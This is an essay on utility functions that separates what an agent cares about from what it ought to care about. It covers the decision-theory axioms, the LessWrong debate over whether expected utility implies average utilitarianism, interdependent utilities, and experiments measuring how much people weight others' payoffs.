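# Whose values count in a utility function: what an agent cares about and what it ought to care about

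## What an agent cares about and what it ought to care about

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected number. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, and its expected number is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Offered either vanilla for certain or a coin toss between chocolate and nothing, it takes the vanilla, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 4. If the chance of chocolate rises to 80 per cent, the gamble is worth 6.4 and the agent takes it. Doubling every number, or adding 5 to each, changes none of these choices, so only the relative sizes of the intervals are meaningful. Here, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent of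 the step from nothing to vanilla. *Utility function*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, uses the same proportions and cautions that the agent does not pursue chocolate to obtain some further thing called utility, and that the theory does not require anyone to like chocolate more than vanilla.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent has a utility function of this kind if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Such an agent is coherent. Whether coherence also commits it to caring about other people, and to caring about them equally, is a separate question, but the word "utility" has obscured the difference.

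### Three things called "utility"

Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness, as the philosopher John Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility*. Writers since then have used the word for at least three quantities: the number that represents an agent's preferences, welfare (how well a life goes for the person who lives it), and the total that a utilitarian wants to maximise. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good. On the usual version, the amount of good is the sum of everyone's welfare, with each person's counted equally.

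In a single choice, all three can favor different options. Suppose a mother has enough money for one place at a summer school. She can keep the money, send her son, who would gain 4 units of welfare, or send a stranger's daughter, who would gain 6. Paying for either child lowers the mother's own welfare by 1 unit, after counting any pleasure she gets from having paid. When she evaluates outcomes by her preferences, she multiplies each person's welfare by a weight, which is 1 for herself and for her son and 0.1 for the other child.

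| Option | Mother's own welfare | Mother's utility | Sum of everyone's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send her son | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Send the stranger's daughter | −1 | −0.4 | 5 |

Keeping the money is best for her, sending her son best satisfies her preferences, and sending the stranger's daughter produces the greatest sum. Anyone who calls all three columns "utility" can appear to prove that she ought to do any of the three.

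Economists have encouraged the confusion between what a person prefers and what is good for her. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that they use "utility" both for a person's good and for the representation of her preferences, and that they usually assume a person prefers one thing to another if and only if it is better for her. The mother is a counterexample, since she prefers an option that is worse for her. Broome also gives an argument that applies to people who care only about themselves. Suppose the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She may sensibly prefer one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. If her utility function assigns 0 to no hours, it must then assign one hour more than half of what it assigns two, although two hours are exactly twice as good. The function also reflects her attitude to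 risk, so it does not measure her good. Broome points out that nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work implies that it should.

Adding utilities across people raises a more basic problem. In *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011), Said Achmiz imagines someone claiming that Bob gets 5 units of utility from an ice cream and Alice 12 from a sunset, for a total of 17. Doubling all of Alice's numbers would represent her preferences equally well but make the total 29, and her choices over gambles would be the same on either scale. A utilitarian therefore needs a scale of welfare common to different people, which their individual utility functions alone don't provide, and Achmiz doubts that anyone can find one.

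The formulas for expected utility and the utilitarian total look alike, which may explain some of the confusion. Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and only one of those outcomes will happen. The utilitarian total is a sum over people who all exist in the same outcome.

### Two questions about whose welfare counts

Whose welfare an agent cares about, and how much, is a descriptive question, and we can largely answer it with a utility function that fits the agent. It is a separate, normative question whose welfare the agent ought to care about. In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman writes that for an economist your utility function describes how you will act, whereas Bentham was telling you how you should act.

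That is a little too simple, because decision theory has its own norms. In *Decision Theory*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson ask what criteria an agent's preferences should satisfy in any circumstances. They call the result a minimal account of rationality, and it sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A decision theorist can criticise the mother for having circular preferences, but not for the 0.1.

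*Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, an essay from the research group QURI, also uses "should" in a modest sense. It separates descriptive utility functions, which are estimates of someone's preferences, from prescriptive ones, which are guesses at what those preferences should be. Typically, the prescriptive case involves one person working out what another would prefer among particular options, given the other person's ultimate values. If Bob reaches for a glass of acid, believing it is beer, his friends can tell him that he should not want it while still reasoning from his own ends. The normative question of whose welfare counts concerns the ends themselves.

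Answers to the descriptive and the normative question vary independently, and for most of the combinations there is a real person to point to.

| Who | Whose welfare moves them | What they think ought to be so |
|---|---|---|
| Achmiz | His mother's much more than a stranger's | The same: partiality is right |
| Peter Singer, on his own giving | His own and his family's more than strangers' | Equal interests ought to get equal weight |
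| A self-described "amoral" effective altruist | Everybody's | Morality may not require this, and may even oppose it |
| An agent with example weights from the *Distinctions* essay | Its own (weight 5) and its family's (weight 3) | No claim either way |

Achmiz explicitly answers both questions. He values his mother much more than a randomly chosen stranger in Mongolia, and he says he is right to. He describes himself as mostly a consequentialist, so he agrees with utilitarians that consequences make actions right or wrong, but he rejects the demand to rank those consequences from no one's point of view in particular. He doubts that his own preferences satisfy the axioms, so he is not a safe example of a coherent agent.

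Singer, a philosopher known for arguing that the affluent ought to give far more to the poor, admits that he is partial and thinks he ought to be less so. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he says that he gives away less than he thinks he should; an earlier magazine profile put his giving at 20 per cent of his income. The essay also questions whether Singer really believes his principle, given that he does not live by it. If moral beliefs had to motivate the people who hold them, his row of the table would be unstable. A critic writing for Patheos, a website about religion, makes the same charge about the money Singer spent on care for his mother, which Singer allowed was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". This case is less clear, because Singer also remarked that things are different when it is your own mother. He may have been starting to revise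 his view of what he ought to do as well as confessing that he fell short of it.

The third person belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He had assumed that he would save five people at the cost of one because morality told him to. Reading the philosopher Bernard Williams led him to give up the view that utilitarianism is the right way to reason morally. He noticed that he still wanted as many minds as possible to have good lives, and that he put this wish first when it conflicted with his moral judgement. His strongest claim is that he helps others in spite of what is morally right, though elsewhere he says only that morality might not require it. Other effective altruists objected that such a general preference is really a moral view. He replied that if whatever he preferred were thereby moral, everybody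 would have a duty to fill the universe with things he happens to like, such as whiteboards and freckles. That seems a good reply as far as it goes, because wanting something is a different attitude from believing that people ought to bring it about, even in someone who has both.

The agent in the last row is hypothetical, but it is certainly coherent, because a utility function defines its preferences. It will give up one unit of its own happiness, worth 5, to get a relative two units, worth 6. If the relative's gain is only 80 per cent likely, its expected value falls to 4.8 and the agent will refuse. The function also gives a weight of 1 to how interesting the universe is, but it leaves out strangers' happiness. We can't determine from these numbers whether the agent ought to have these preferences.

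Achmiz, Singer and this last agent are all partial, but they disagree about whether they ought to be. The effective altruist wants much the same thing as a convinced utilitarian and disagrees only about what an agent ought to care about.

### An inference from expected utility to utilitarianism

It is easy to confuse what an agent cares about with what it ought to care about, and one forum discussion shows in unusual detail how this happens. PhilGoetz's post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, which had appeared on the discussion site LessWrong by April 2009, argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory should probably accept average utilitarianism too. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person, and gives the same ranking as ordinary utilitarianism when the number of people is fixed.

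PhilGoetz argued by analogy. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks prospects by its average utility over the possible outcomes, so it is indifferent between a prospect in which one possible future self gets 10 and another gets 0, and one in which both get 5. An average utilitarian makes the same judgement about different people. PhilGoetz reasoned that if the axioms are right for averaging over possible futures, they are probably right for averaging over people. He concluded that one must either become an average utilitarian or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility. He did not think the theorem itself dictates how a person values a single outcome.

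The most useful reply used *w* for each individual's welfare and *f* for the function whose expected value the decision-maker maximises. The axioms guarantee that a coherent decision-maker has some *f*, but they do not tie *f* to the *w*'s in any particular way. The discussion illustrates the difference with a decision-maker that ranks distributions of welfare by adding up ln(*w* + 1) for each person. Two people at 10 and 0 then score ln 11, about 2.4, while two people at 5 and 5 score ln 36, about 3.6. An average utilitarian is indifferent between the two distributions. This decision-maker prefers the equal one, and it is still coherent as long as it maximises the expected value of its own score when it faces a gamble.

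PhilGoetz answered that a transformed utility function is only another utility function, and that the agent must still maximise its expectation. He was right, but this only requires the agent to average *f* over possible outcomes. It does not follow that the agent must average *w* over people, as average utilitarianism requires.

Another participant, Wei Dai, also found a weakness in the analogy, in its use of the independence axiom. Applied to populations instead of gambles, the axiom requires that if one group's situation is better than another's, adding the same extra people to both must not change the ranking. Someone who dislikes a wide gap between the best-off and the worst-off will reject this. Such a person prefers two people at 5 and 5 to two people at 8 and 10. Adding a third person at 10 to each pair widens the gap in the first to 5 but leaves the gap in the second at 2, so the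 preference flips. Assuming the axiom for populations therefore assumes most of what PhilGoetz wanted to prove, even if one thinks this person is wrong to care about gaps.

He then tried an example with balloons. Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home and never remember who got the last balloon. Both like balloons, Veronica slightly more, and you have one to give away each day. An expected utility maximiser must give it to Veronica every time only if it values each day separately. A commenter pointed out that a utility function can rank whole histories of the world, and can assign a low number to those in which Veronica gets every balloon. An agent with that function would keep a tally and share the balloons out, mostly to Veronica, without violating any axiom. Another participant accepted that this maximises a utility function, but observed that it does not maximise the sum or average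 of everybody's utility, as utilitarianism requires. In the same discussion, steven0461 wrote that "most expected utility maximizers are not utilitarians".

PhilGoetz was left with the narrower question of why it is unreasonable to reject independence for gambles if it is reasonable to reject it for distributions among people. The question is fair, but it challenges the independence axiom and doesn't give anyone a reason to weigh strangers equally.

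The central objection to arguments from coherence to utilitarianism is that an agent can have a coherent utility function and still reject utilitarianism. If so, coherence alone does not establish utilitarianism, though utilitarianism may still be true. Assessing the objection requires checking whether the axioms of coherence leave the content of preferences open. It also requires asking whether an agent that favors some people over others has any reason to accept the premises that other arguments add to coherence. The most important of these arguments are the theorems of the economist John Harsanyi, which derive a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who accepts such a sum still has to determine whose preferences to include and how to weight them. An agent that rejects all these arguments without contradicting itself could still be mistaken if some things are worth caring about regardless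 of what anyone prefers.

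## What coherence requires and what it leaves open

Whether a coherent agent can reject utilitarianism depends on how much the four axioms require. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states them as conditions on when one prospect is better than another, and the same conditions apply to preferences.

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it also likes the first at least as much as the third. The mother choosing about the summer school would violate transitivity if she preferred her son's place to the money, the money to the stranger's place, and the stranger's place to her son's. She would then pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with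 the option she started with.

Independence requires that an agent who prefers one prospect to another keep that preference when the same chance of a third prospect is added to both. Suppose the mother prefers her son's place to the stranger's, then hears that the school may close, in which case she will keep her money whichever child she has signed up. The news gives her no reason to switch children.

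Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value between outcomes. If an agent prefers a first prospect to a second and the second to a third, it must prefer some gamble between the first and the third to having the second for certain, and it must prefer having the second for certain to some other gamble between them. For an agent that prefers an excellent dinner to a mediocre one and a mediocre one to death, continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for the better dinner. People accept such risks when they cross busy roads to reach good restaurants.

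None of these conditions mentions a particular outcome. Each one relates some of an agent's preferences to others.

### How indifference produces a scale

To show how utilities get their numbers, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk imagine someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries in between. This person chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. The person prefers the gamble when *s* is 1 and the strawberry when *s* is 0. The axioms guarantee exactly one value in between at which the person is indifferent, and that value is the strawberry's utility on a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana.

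Suppose this method gives the strawberry a utility of 0.6 and an apple a utility of 0.2. The person must prefer the strawberry, because it is equivalent to a better chance of a banana. If the person is offered an even chance of a strawberry or an apple, independence lets us replace each fruit with its equivalent gamble. The result is a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4, so the prospect's utility is 0.4, the average of the two fruits' utilities. Expected utility theory averages utilities because of how probabilities multiply and add, and the agent need not enjoy or believe in averages.

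We chose bananas and coconuts as endpoints arbitrarily. If we instead gave grapes 1 and lemons 0, bananas might get 0.9 and coconuts 0.4, which would move the strawberry to 0.7 and the apple to 0.5. As with the ice cream, the relative sizes of the intervals stay the same. Once we decide which outcome gets 0 and which gets 1, the agent's preferences determine every other number.

A more drastic change, such as squaring the original numbers, would not work. It would keep the fruits in order, with 0.36 for the strawberry and 0.04 for the apple, but it would make the predictions about gambles wrong. An even chance of those two fruits would now average 0.20, while a 40 per cent chance of a banana would still average 0.40, although the person is indifferent between the two gambles.

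*Pinpointing Utility*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example of what coherence requires. Someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. The same person is indifferent between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun in place of the usual rain. If an ordinary day has a utility of 0 and the sandwich adds 1, the whale day is worth 500 and the sunny day about 3.3, so this person must also be indifferent between certain sun and a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale. Coherence doesn't require anyone to want to be a whale, but it does require a person with the first two attitudes to have the third.

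### Three coherent agents

The same freedom applies to caring about people. Suppose an agent can choose one of three outcomes, which give welfare to the agent, its child and a stranger.

| Outcome (self, child, stranger) | Score with weights 1, 0, 0 | Score with weights 1, 2, 0.1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 9) | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

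The egoist in the second column takes the 6 for itself. The partial parent in the third column gives the child 5, and the impartial agent in the last column gives the stranger 9.

All three are coherent if they rank prospects by their expected scores. Either two expected scores are equal or one is larger, so the ranking is complete. It is transitive because "larger than" and "equal to" are. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others shrinks the difference between their expected scores but can't reverse it, so independence holds. Continuity holds because gradually shifting probability from the worst prospect to the best moves the expected score through every value in between.

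Coherence does constrain the parent once some of its preferences are in place. The parent values its own 6 as much as a 60 per cent chance of the child's 5, with nobody getting anything otherwise, and the stranger's 9 as much as a 9 per cent chance of the child's 5. Those two figures were up to the parent, but together they imply that the stranger's 9 must be as good as a 15 per cent chance of the parent's own 6, just as the value of the sunny day followed in the whale example. If the parent named any other figure, its three answers would conflict.

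Economists often write preferences of this kind as

Uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ

where uⱼ is the welfare of person *j*, wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to it, and Uᵢ is the agent's utility. The sum runs over everyone, including the agent. Only the ratios between an agent's weights matter, and they presuppose the common scale of welfare that Achmiz doubts anyone can find.

Coherence doesn't require a weighted sum. In *A Survey of Theories of the Family* (1995), the economist Theodore Bergstrom describes a wider class of benevolent preferences, in which an agent's utility only has to rise as other people do better by their own standards. He also describes a still wider class that includes spite and a liking for equality. The axioms would also allow an agent with a weight of −1 on the stranger, which would accept a loss to itself to inflict a larger one on him. *Pinpointing Utility* concludes that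 the theorem leaves the choice between hedonism, utilitarianism and other views to the agent.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. One concerns a parent that prefers any gain for the child, however small or unlikely, to any gain for itself, and considers its own welfare only to break ties. This parent ranks 1 unit for the child above 1 unit for itself, and 1 unit for itself above nothing for anybody. Continuity then requires some positive chance of the child's unit to be so small that the parent would rather keep its own certain unit. No positive chance is that small for this parent, so its preferences are incoherent. A parent that gives the child a weight of a million is coherent and would behave almost identically. Continuity therefore excludes infinite weights, but it doesn't favour the parent, the child or the stranger.

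The other qualification is that whether preferences are coherent depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, because he would feel like a coward if he stayed home instead of going to the mountains. His preferences look circular, but not if we treat staying home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone to Rome. This seems a fair way to understand him, but if any difference in circumstances could make a different outcome, no pattern of choices would ever violate transitivity. For transitivity to rule anything out, we have to say which differences a rational agent may care about. Broome discusses a case like this and concludes that consistency can't constrain preferences without some standards for their content.

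The difference between one's own child and a stranger is about as clear an example as anyone could offer of a difference that people have reason to care about. A utilitarian might still claim that a rational agent must not care which of them receives a benefit, which would make the partial parent irrational. But the utilitarian would need to argue for this restriction separately, and it would amount to assuming impartiality, which was the point in dispute.

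### When people care about each other's total utility

A mother may be happy partly because her son is happy, and he may be happy partly because she is. Bergstrom writes that such "interlinked joys and sorrows may feed on each other in curious ways", and that economists generally want to disentangle them into preferences about who gets what.

Take two people, each of whom adds half of the other's total utility to their own welfare:

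U₁ = u₁ + 0.5U₂

U₂ = u₂ + 0.5U₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.25U₁. Collecting the terms in U₁ and dividing by 0.75 then gives

U₁ = (4/3)u₁ + (2/3)u₂

and the second person's utility is the mirror image. To make sense of the circularity, Bergstrom supposes that each person reacts to how happy the other was in the previous period. If their own welfare is 6 and 3, and they begin by considering only that, their totals go from 6 and 3 to 7.5 and 6, then to 9 and 6.75, and settle towards 10 and 8.

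The weights 4/3 and 2/3 are in the same ratio as 1 and 0.5, so the first person makes the same choices as someone who simply gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own. Mutual affection has not made the first person care more about the second, though it may look that way. Whenever feedback between two people settles down like this, it changes the numbers without affecting their choices.

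Caring about another person's total utility can also mean caring about a third person. Suppose a mother adds half of her son's total utility to her own welfare, the son adds half of his friend's total utility to his, and the friend counts only his own welfare. The mother's utility is then her own welfare plus half of her son's and a quarter of the friend's, even if she has no separate interest in the friend. If her son would give up something for his friend, she has a reason to want the friend to do well.

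The economist Miles Kimball extended the idea to an endless family line in which each generation cares about the total utility of its parents and of its children. Bergstrom reports that the system is well behaved if the two coefficients add up to less than 1, and each generation then gives some weight to the welfare of all its ancestors and descendants. If both coefficients are 0.4, for example, the weights relative to one's own are a half for children, a quarter for grandchildren and an eighth for great-grandchildren, with the same weights for parents, grandparents and great-grandparents. A woman and her granddaughter will then agree about how to divide resources among the generations after them both, but disagree about transfers between the two of them, because each gives the other's welfare only a quarter of the weight she gives her own.

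The feedback can also be too strong to give each person a definite utility. If each person adds the whole of the other's utility to their own welfare, so that U₁ = u₁ + U₂ and U₂ = u₂ + U₁, adding the equations and cancelling leaves u₁ + u₂ = 0. There is no finite solution unless the two people's welfare sums to zero, in which case there are infinitely many. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give an example from the economist David Pearce in which both people have a welfare of 1, so each one's utility would have to be 1 higher than the other's.

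If both coefficients are 2, the equations have an absurd solution. The first person's utility is −(u₁ + 2u₂)/3, so two people who are devoted to each other are worse off whenever either of them enjoys something more. Pearce explained the problem by tracing how each person's utility adjusts to the other's. If the first person loses 1 unit, the second loses 2, then the first loses another 4, and the losses keep growing without end. Ray and Vohra also mention a case where each person's utility is the square root of the other's. The equations hold if both utilities are 0 or if both are 1, so the same two people in the same circumstances could both be happy or both be unhappy.

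For two people with non-negative coefficients, Bergstrom's condition for a well-behaved solution is that the coefficients multiply to less than 1, so one of them can be large. With coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, the first person's utility is 4u₁ + 6u₂. This person cares more about the other's welfare than about their own, and the solution is still well-behaved. When the product is greater than 1, Bergstrom finds that in any remaining disagreement over an efficient division, each person wants the other to have the better part. For larger groups, it is enough that each person's coefficients on everyone else add up to less than 1. Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) covers when interdependent utilities induce a unique utility function for each person over allocations, and which changes to the equations preserve the preferences those functions represent.

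These conditions don't limit how much a coherent agent may care about others. Two people can each give both people's welfare a weight of 1, with U₁ = U₂ = u₁ + u₂. They are then perfectly impartial between themselves, and their utilities are finite and easy to calculate. The earlier equations failed to describe any preferences over outcomes because each person's utility depended on the other's and that dependence didn't diminish. Whether including people's total utility counts somebody's welfare twice is an ethical question that coherence doesn't settle.

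### Whose preference it is and what it is about

An agent's utility function can also count the welfare of others. Inferring "only I count in it" from "it is my utility function" confuses whose preference it is with what the preference is about. The partial parent has a preference about its child's welfare, and the impartial agent's utility function in the table is its own just as much as the egoist's is.

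In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, Peter de Blanc responds to a more sophisticated version of the objection. The outside world affects your decisions only through your state of mind, so, the argument goes, your utility function can take only states of your mind as inputs, and you can judge between outcomes only by the experiences you expect to have. If you say you would die to save other people, the reply is that you must expect enough satisfaction in your last moments to outweigh the rest of your life.

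De Blanc thinks this is psychologically unrealistic because a few moments can't hold a lifetime's worth of satisfaction, though he admits he has no good reference for the claim. His main answer is about how the calculation works. When you evaluate a plan, you imagine the futures it might lead to, each containing an imagined version of you. The calculation happens in your present mind, but its inputs can be anything in those futures, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. They don't have to come from the mind of your imagined future self. Preferences based on any of these features can satisfy the axioms.

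A comment on his post offers a good test. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. If your friend takes the first, he recovers, but you believe for the rest of your life that he is dead. If you take the second, he dies, but you believe for the rest of your life that he recovered and moved far away, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cares only about their own future experiences should choose the second pill. Most people who love their friend would presumably choose the first, and it would be strange to explain that choice by the experiences they expect, since they expect a lifetime of grief.

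A defender of the objection can appeal instead to what you feel at the moment of choice. Another commenter suggested that you may say you would die for others because it pleases you now to think of yourself as that sort of person, and that you might go through with it because betraying this image would hurt more. Some people may well be like this. But the explanation is less convincing for the pills, where a minute's pride has to outweigh decades of misery. It also doesn't account for why saving the friend brings pride or relief, and the most natural explanation is that you already want him to live.

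A third argument in the discussion is that an agent has access only to its perceptions and internal state. It has to reconstruct the world from these before it can evaluate the world, so any utility function it can calculate is a function of perceptions. This is true of an agent's evidence, but a person choosing between the pills ranks the outcomes by whether the friend survives. The person relies on present evidence to predict that the first pill will work, and knows that all later evidence will indicate that it didn't.

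Distinguishing the owner of a utility function from its object also clarifies self-sacrifice. When the partial parent gives up its 6 so that the child gets 5, its welfare falls from 6 to 0 while its utility rises from 6 to 10. An agent can sacrifice its welfare for others, but it makes no sense to say that it sacrifices its utility for them, because its utility already includes whatever it cares about in them. If acting to raise its own utility makes the parent selfish, then the impartial agent is selfish too, and the word no longer distinguishes the three agents.

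The distinction also prevents the opposite mistake of thinking that my preferences become partly yours when I care about your welfare. If I give your welfare a weight of 1, I care about you as much as myself, but that weight is still my preference. You might want me to give you a weight of 5, or to leave you alone.

### Whether people have utility functions at all

Several commenters on de Blanc's post assumed that people don't maximise utility. Others replied that any agent whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser. Both claims can be true, because an agent can be modelled as a maximiser without actually maximising utility.

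One commenter illustrated the permissive view with somebody who prefers Alaska when in Boston, Boston when in California, and California when in Alaska. This person drives in circles, and a utility function can reward every leg of the journey. Others pointed out that the preferences are then about moving from one place to another and are no longer circular. We can fit a function to anybody's behaviour in this way. One that assigns 1 to whatever a woman does and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't show whether she cares about her child.

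A more demanding version of the claim, that people have stable preferences among outcomes described in ordinary terms and that these preferences satisfy the axioms, seems to be false. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options, so holding both preferences violates the independence axiom.

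If people are incoherent, a set of weights can only approximate what they care about. This matters to anyone who hopes that becoming coherent would make people more impartial. The logical claim that a coherent agent may care about anyone or no one would still hold, even if there were no coherent agents.

Suppose the partial parent's judgements are inconsistent at first. It regards its own 6 as equivalent to a 60 per cent chance of the child's 5, and the stranger's 9 as equivalent to a 9 per cent chance of the child's 5. But it regards the stranger's 9 as equivalent to a 40 per cent chance of its own 6, when the first two figures imply 15 per cent. It has to revise at least one of these judgements.

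| Judgement it revises | Resulting weights (self, child, stranger) |
|---|---|
| Stranger against self | 1, 2, 0.1 |
| Stranger against child | 1, 2, 0.27 |
| Self against child | 1, 5.3, 0.27 |

The axioms require a revision but don't determine which one. Depending on the revision the parent chooses, the stranger's weight can be either a tenth or more than a quarter of the parent's own, and the child's can be either two or five times the parent's own.

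It might also decline to revise anything. *Pinpointing Utility* generally favours the axioms, but it calls the attraction of consistency just another intuition to weigh against the rest, and it asks whether resolving an inconsistency removes garbage or loses valuable information. That is a reasonable worry about the confused parent, whose 40 per cent may reflect real sympathy for the stranger that its other answers left out.

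### Behaviour or reflection

Even a perfectly coherent person can act in ways she would not endorse. Economists often infer what they call revealed preferences from choices alone. A 2011 post, *How to determine your utility function*, calls this the wrong method for someone trying to find out what she wants. If her past decisions determined her utility function, she would already be perfectly rational and could never discover that she had been failing to get what she wanted. The post advises her to look beyond those decisions and to start by recognising that the function ranks entire histories of the world.

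Behaviour is observable, and a utility function that fits it can help us predict what a person will do next. But if we fit a function this way, we count forgetfulness and weakness of will as preferences. If Singer gives away less than he thinks he should, a function fitted to his bank statements will put a high weight on his family and a low one on strangers, and it won't reflect his dissatisfaction with how much he gives.

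A function based on reflection can include the dissatisfaction, but the result may depend on how long the person has reflected. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* recommends stating how long someone has deliberated, on a scale from 1 hour to 10,000 hours in powers of ten. Reflection may not lead to a single function, since two people with the same starting preferences could read the same arguments in a different order and come to care about different things. Nobody has spent 10,000 hours examining how much to care about a stranger, so claims about what people would value after that much reflection are mostly guesses.

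The function fitted to a person's behaviour is better for predicting her choices, while the reflective function is better for helping her get what she wants, provided she has done enough of the reflection for us to know roughly what it contains. The two can give other people very different weights, and both can be coherent.

The reflective function does not by itself answer the normative question, even though people who reflect on their preferences usually ask themselves what they ought to want. If the mother's weight on a stranger rises from 0.1 after an hour of thought to 0.5 after 10,000 hours, we learn how her values change with reflection. To conclude that 0.5 is closer to the weight she ought to give, we also need the premise that longer reflection brings people closer to what is worth caring about.

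## How much weight people give to others and how much they think they should

The partial parent's weights of 1, 2 and 0.1 were made up for the example. To find out what weights real people have, economists and psychologists ask them to divide money. Someone who gives up a dollar so that another person gets two puts at least half as much weight on the other person's dollars as on her own. These weights on dollars are also weights on welfare only if a dollar does both people equal good, which none of these experiments establishes. Other studies collect judgements about how people ought to treat relatives and strangers, which are evidence of the weights people think they should give rather than the weights they do give.

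### Giving at changing prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether generous people make consistent choices. They had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often a different number to each person, and each point paid 10 cents. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if she kept them and 2 points each if she passed them on, so she gave up 10 cents for every 20 cents the other student received. In other decisions, she had to give up more than the other student received. Most students made eight of these decisions and 34 made eleven. The experimenters then paid out one decision, picked at random.

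Suppose a student divides 40 tokens between herself and another person. Each token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point to the other person if she gives it away. She keeps 5, so she gets 15 points and the other person gets 35. Later she divides another 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her or 3 to the other person. This time she keeps 35, so she gets 35 points and the other person gets 15. In the first decision, she could have produced the second outcome with about 27 tokens and used the rest to give both of them more points. In the second decision, she could likewise have produced the first outcome with about 27 tokens. No utility function that rises with both people's points can account for both choices.

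GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out conflicts of this kind, including those that appear only across a chain of choices. If she picks A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, she must not pick C when A would have cost less than her whole budget. A single well-behaved utility function can explain a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

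Eighteen of the 176 students violated the axiom. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the conflict, and only three had violations that Andreoni and Miller counted as serious. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the axiom over eight decisions and 95 per cent did over eleven. As a group, the real students were clearly not choosing at random. But about a fifth of random choosers would pass the eight-decision version, so a pass is only weak evidence that a particular student wasn't choosing at random.

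In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) gave 76 Berkeley undergraduates a harder test of 50 decisions each. Only eight had no violations of consistency, and all eight kept everything every time, so every student who gave anything away was inconsistent at least once. Most of the inconsistencies were small. On an index where 1 is perfect consistency, 54 of the 76 students scored above 0.90, while simulated random choosers averaged 0.60 and only 12 out of 25,000 scored above 0.90. Most people who care about others therefore seem to have roughly consistent preferences about giving, at least over about an hour in a laboratory.

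These preferences are among payments that involve no risk. A student could satisfy GARP perfectly and still violate independence when choosing between gambles, as many people do in Allais's example, so passing the test is not enough to make her preferences coherent.

### How the students' weights differed

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the choices of 76 of the students exactly fitted one of three simple utility functions. The last column of the table also includes the other students, each assigned to the nearest of the three.

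| What the student maximises | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 40 students | 47% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 25 students | 30% |
| The sum of the two payoffs | 11 students | 22% |

The students in the middle row always equalised the payoffs, even when this was wasteful. Their preferences are not a weighted sum of the kind described earlier, because how much they care about another point for the stranger depends on whether the student or the stranger has fewer points. Students in the bottom row allocated all the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, themselves or the stranger.

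For the students who were close to a type without matching it, Andreoni and Miller estimated the function

U = (a·xᵖ + (1 − a)·yᵖ)^(1/p)

where x is the student's own payoff, y is the other person's, and a is the weight on oneself. If p is 1, this is a weighted sum. As p falls, the student cares more about whichever of them has less. The estimates of a were 0.76 for the nearly selfish, 0.65 for the near-equalisers and 0.58 for those who nearly maximised the sum. The other person's payoff therefore had about a third, a half and three quarters of the weight of their own, although the comparison is rough because p also differed between the groups.

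The Berkeley students were just as varied, but in different proportions. Twenty of the 76 were perfectly selfish, only two always maximised the total payoff, and two came close to always equalising payoffs. Fisman and his co-authors estimated individual utility functions for 45 students who gave something away and whose choices were reasonably consistent. Of these, 22 leaned towards raising the total payoff and 14 towards reducing the difference between payoffs. In a review of the influence of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the economist Catherine Eckel credits it with first showing that people differ markedly in their preferences for giving.

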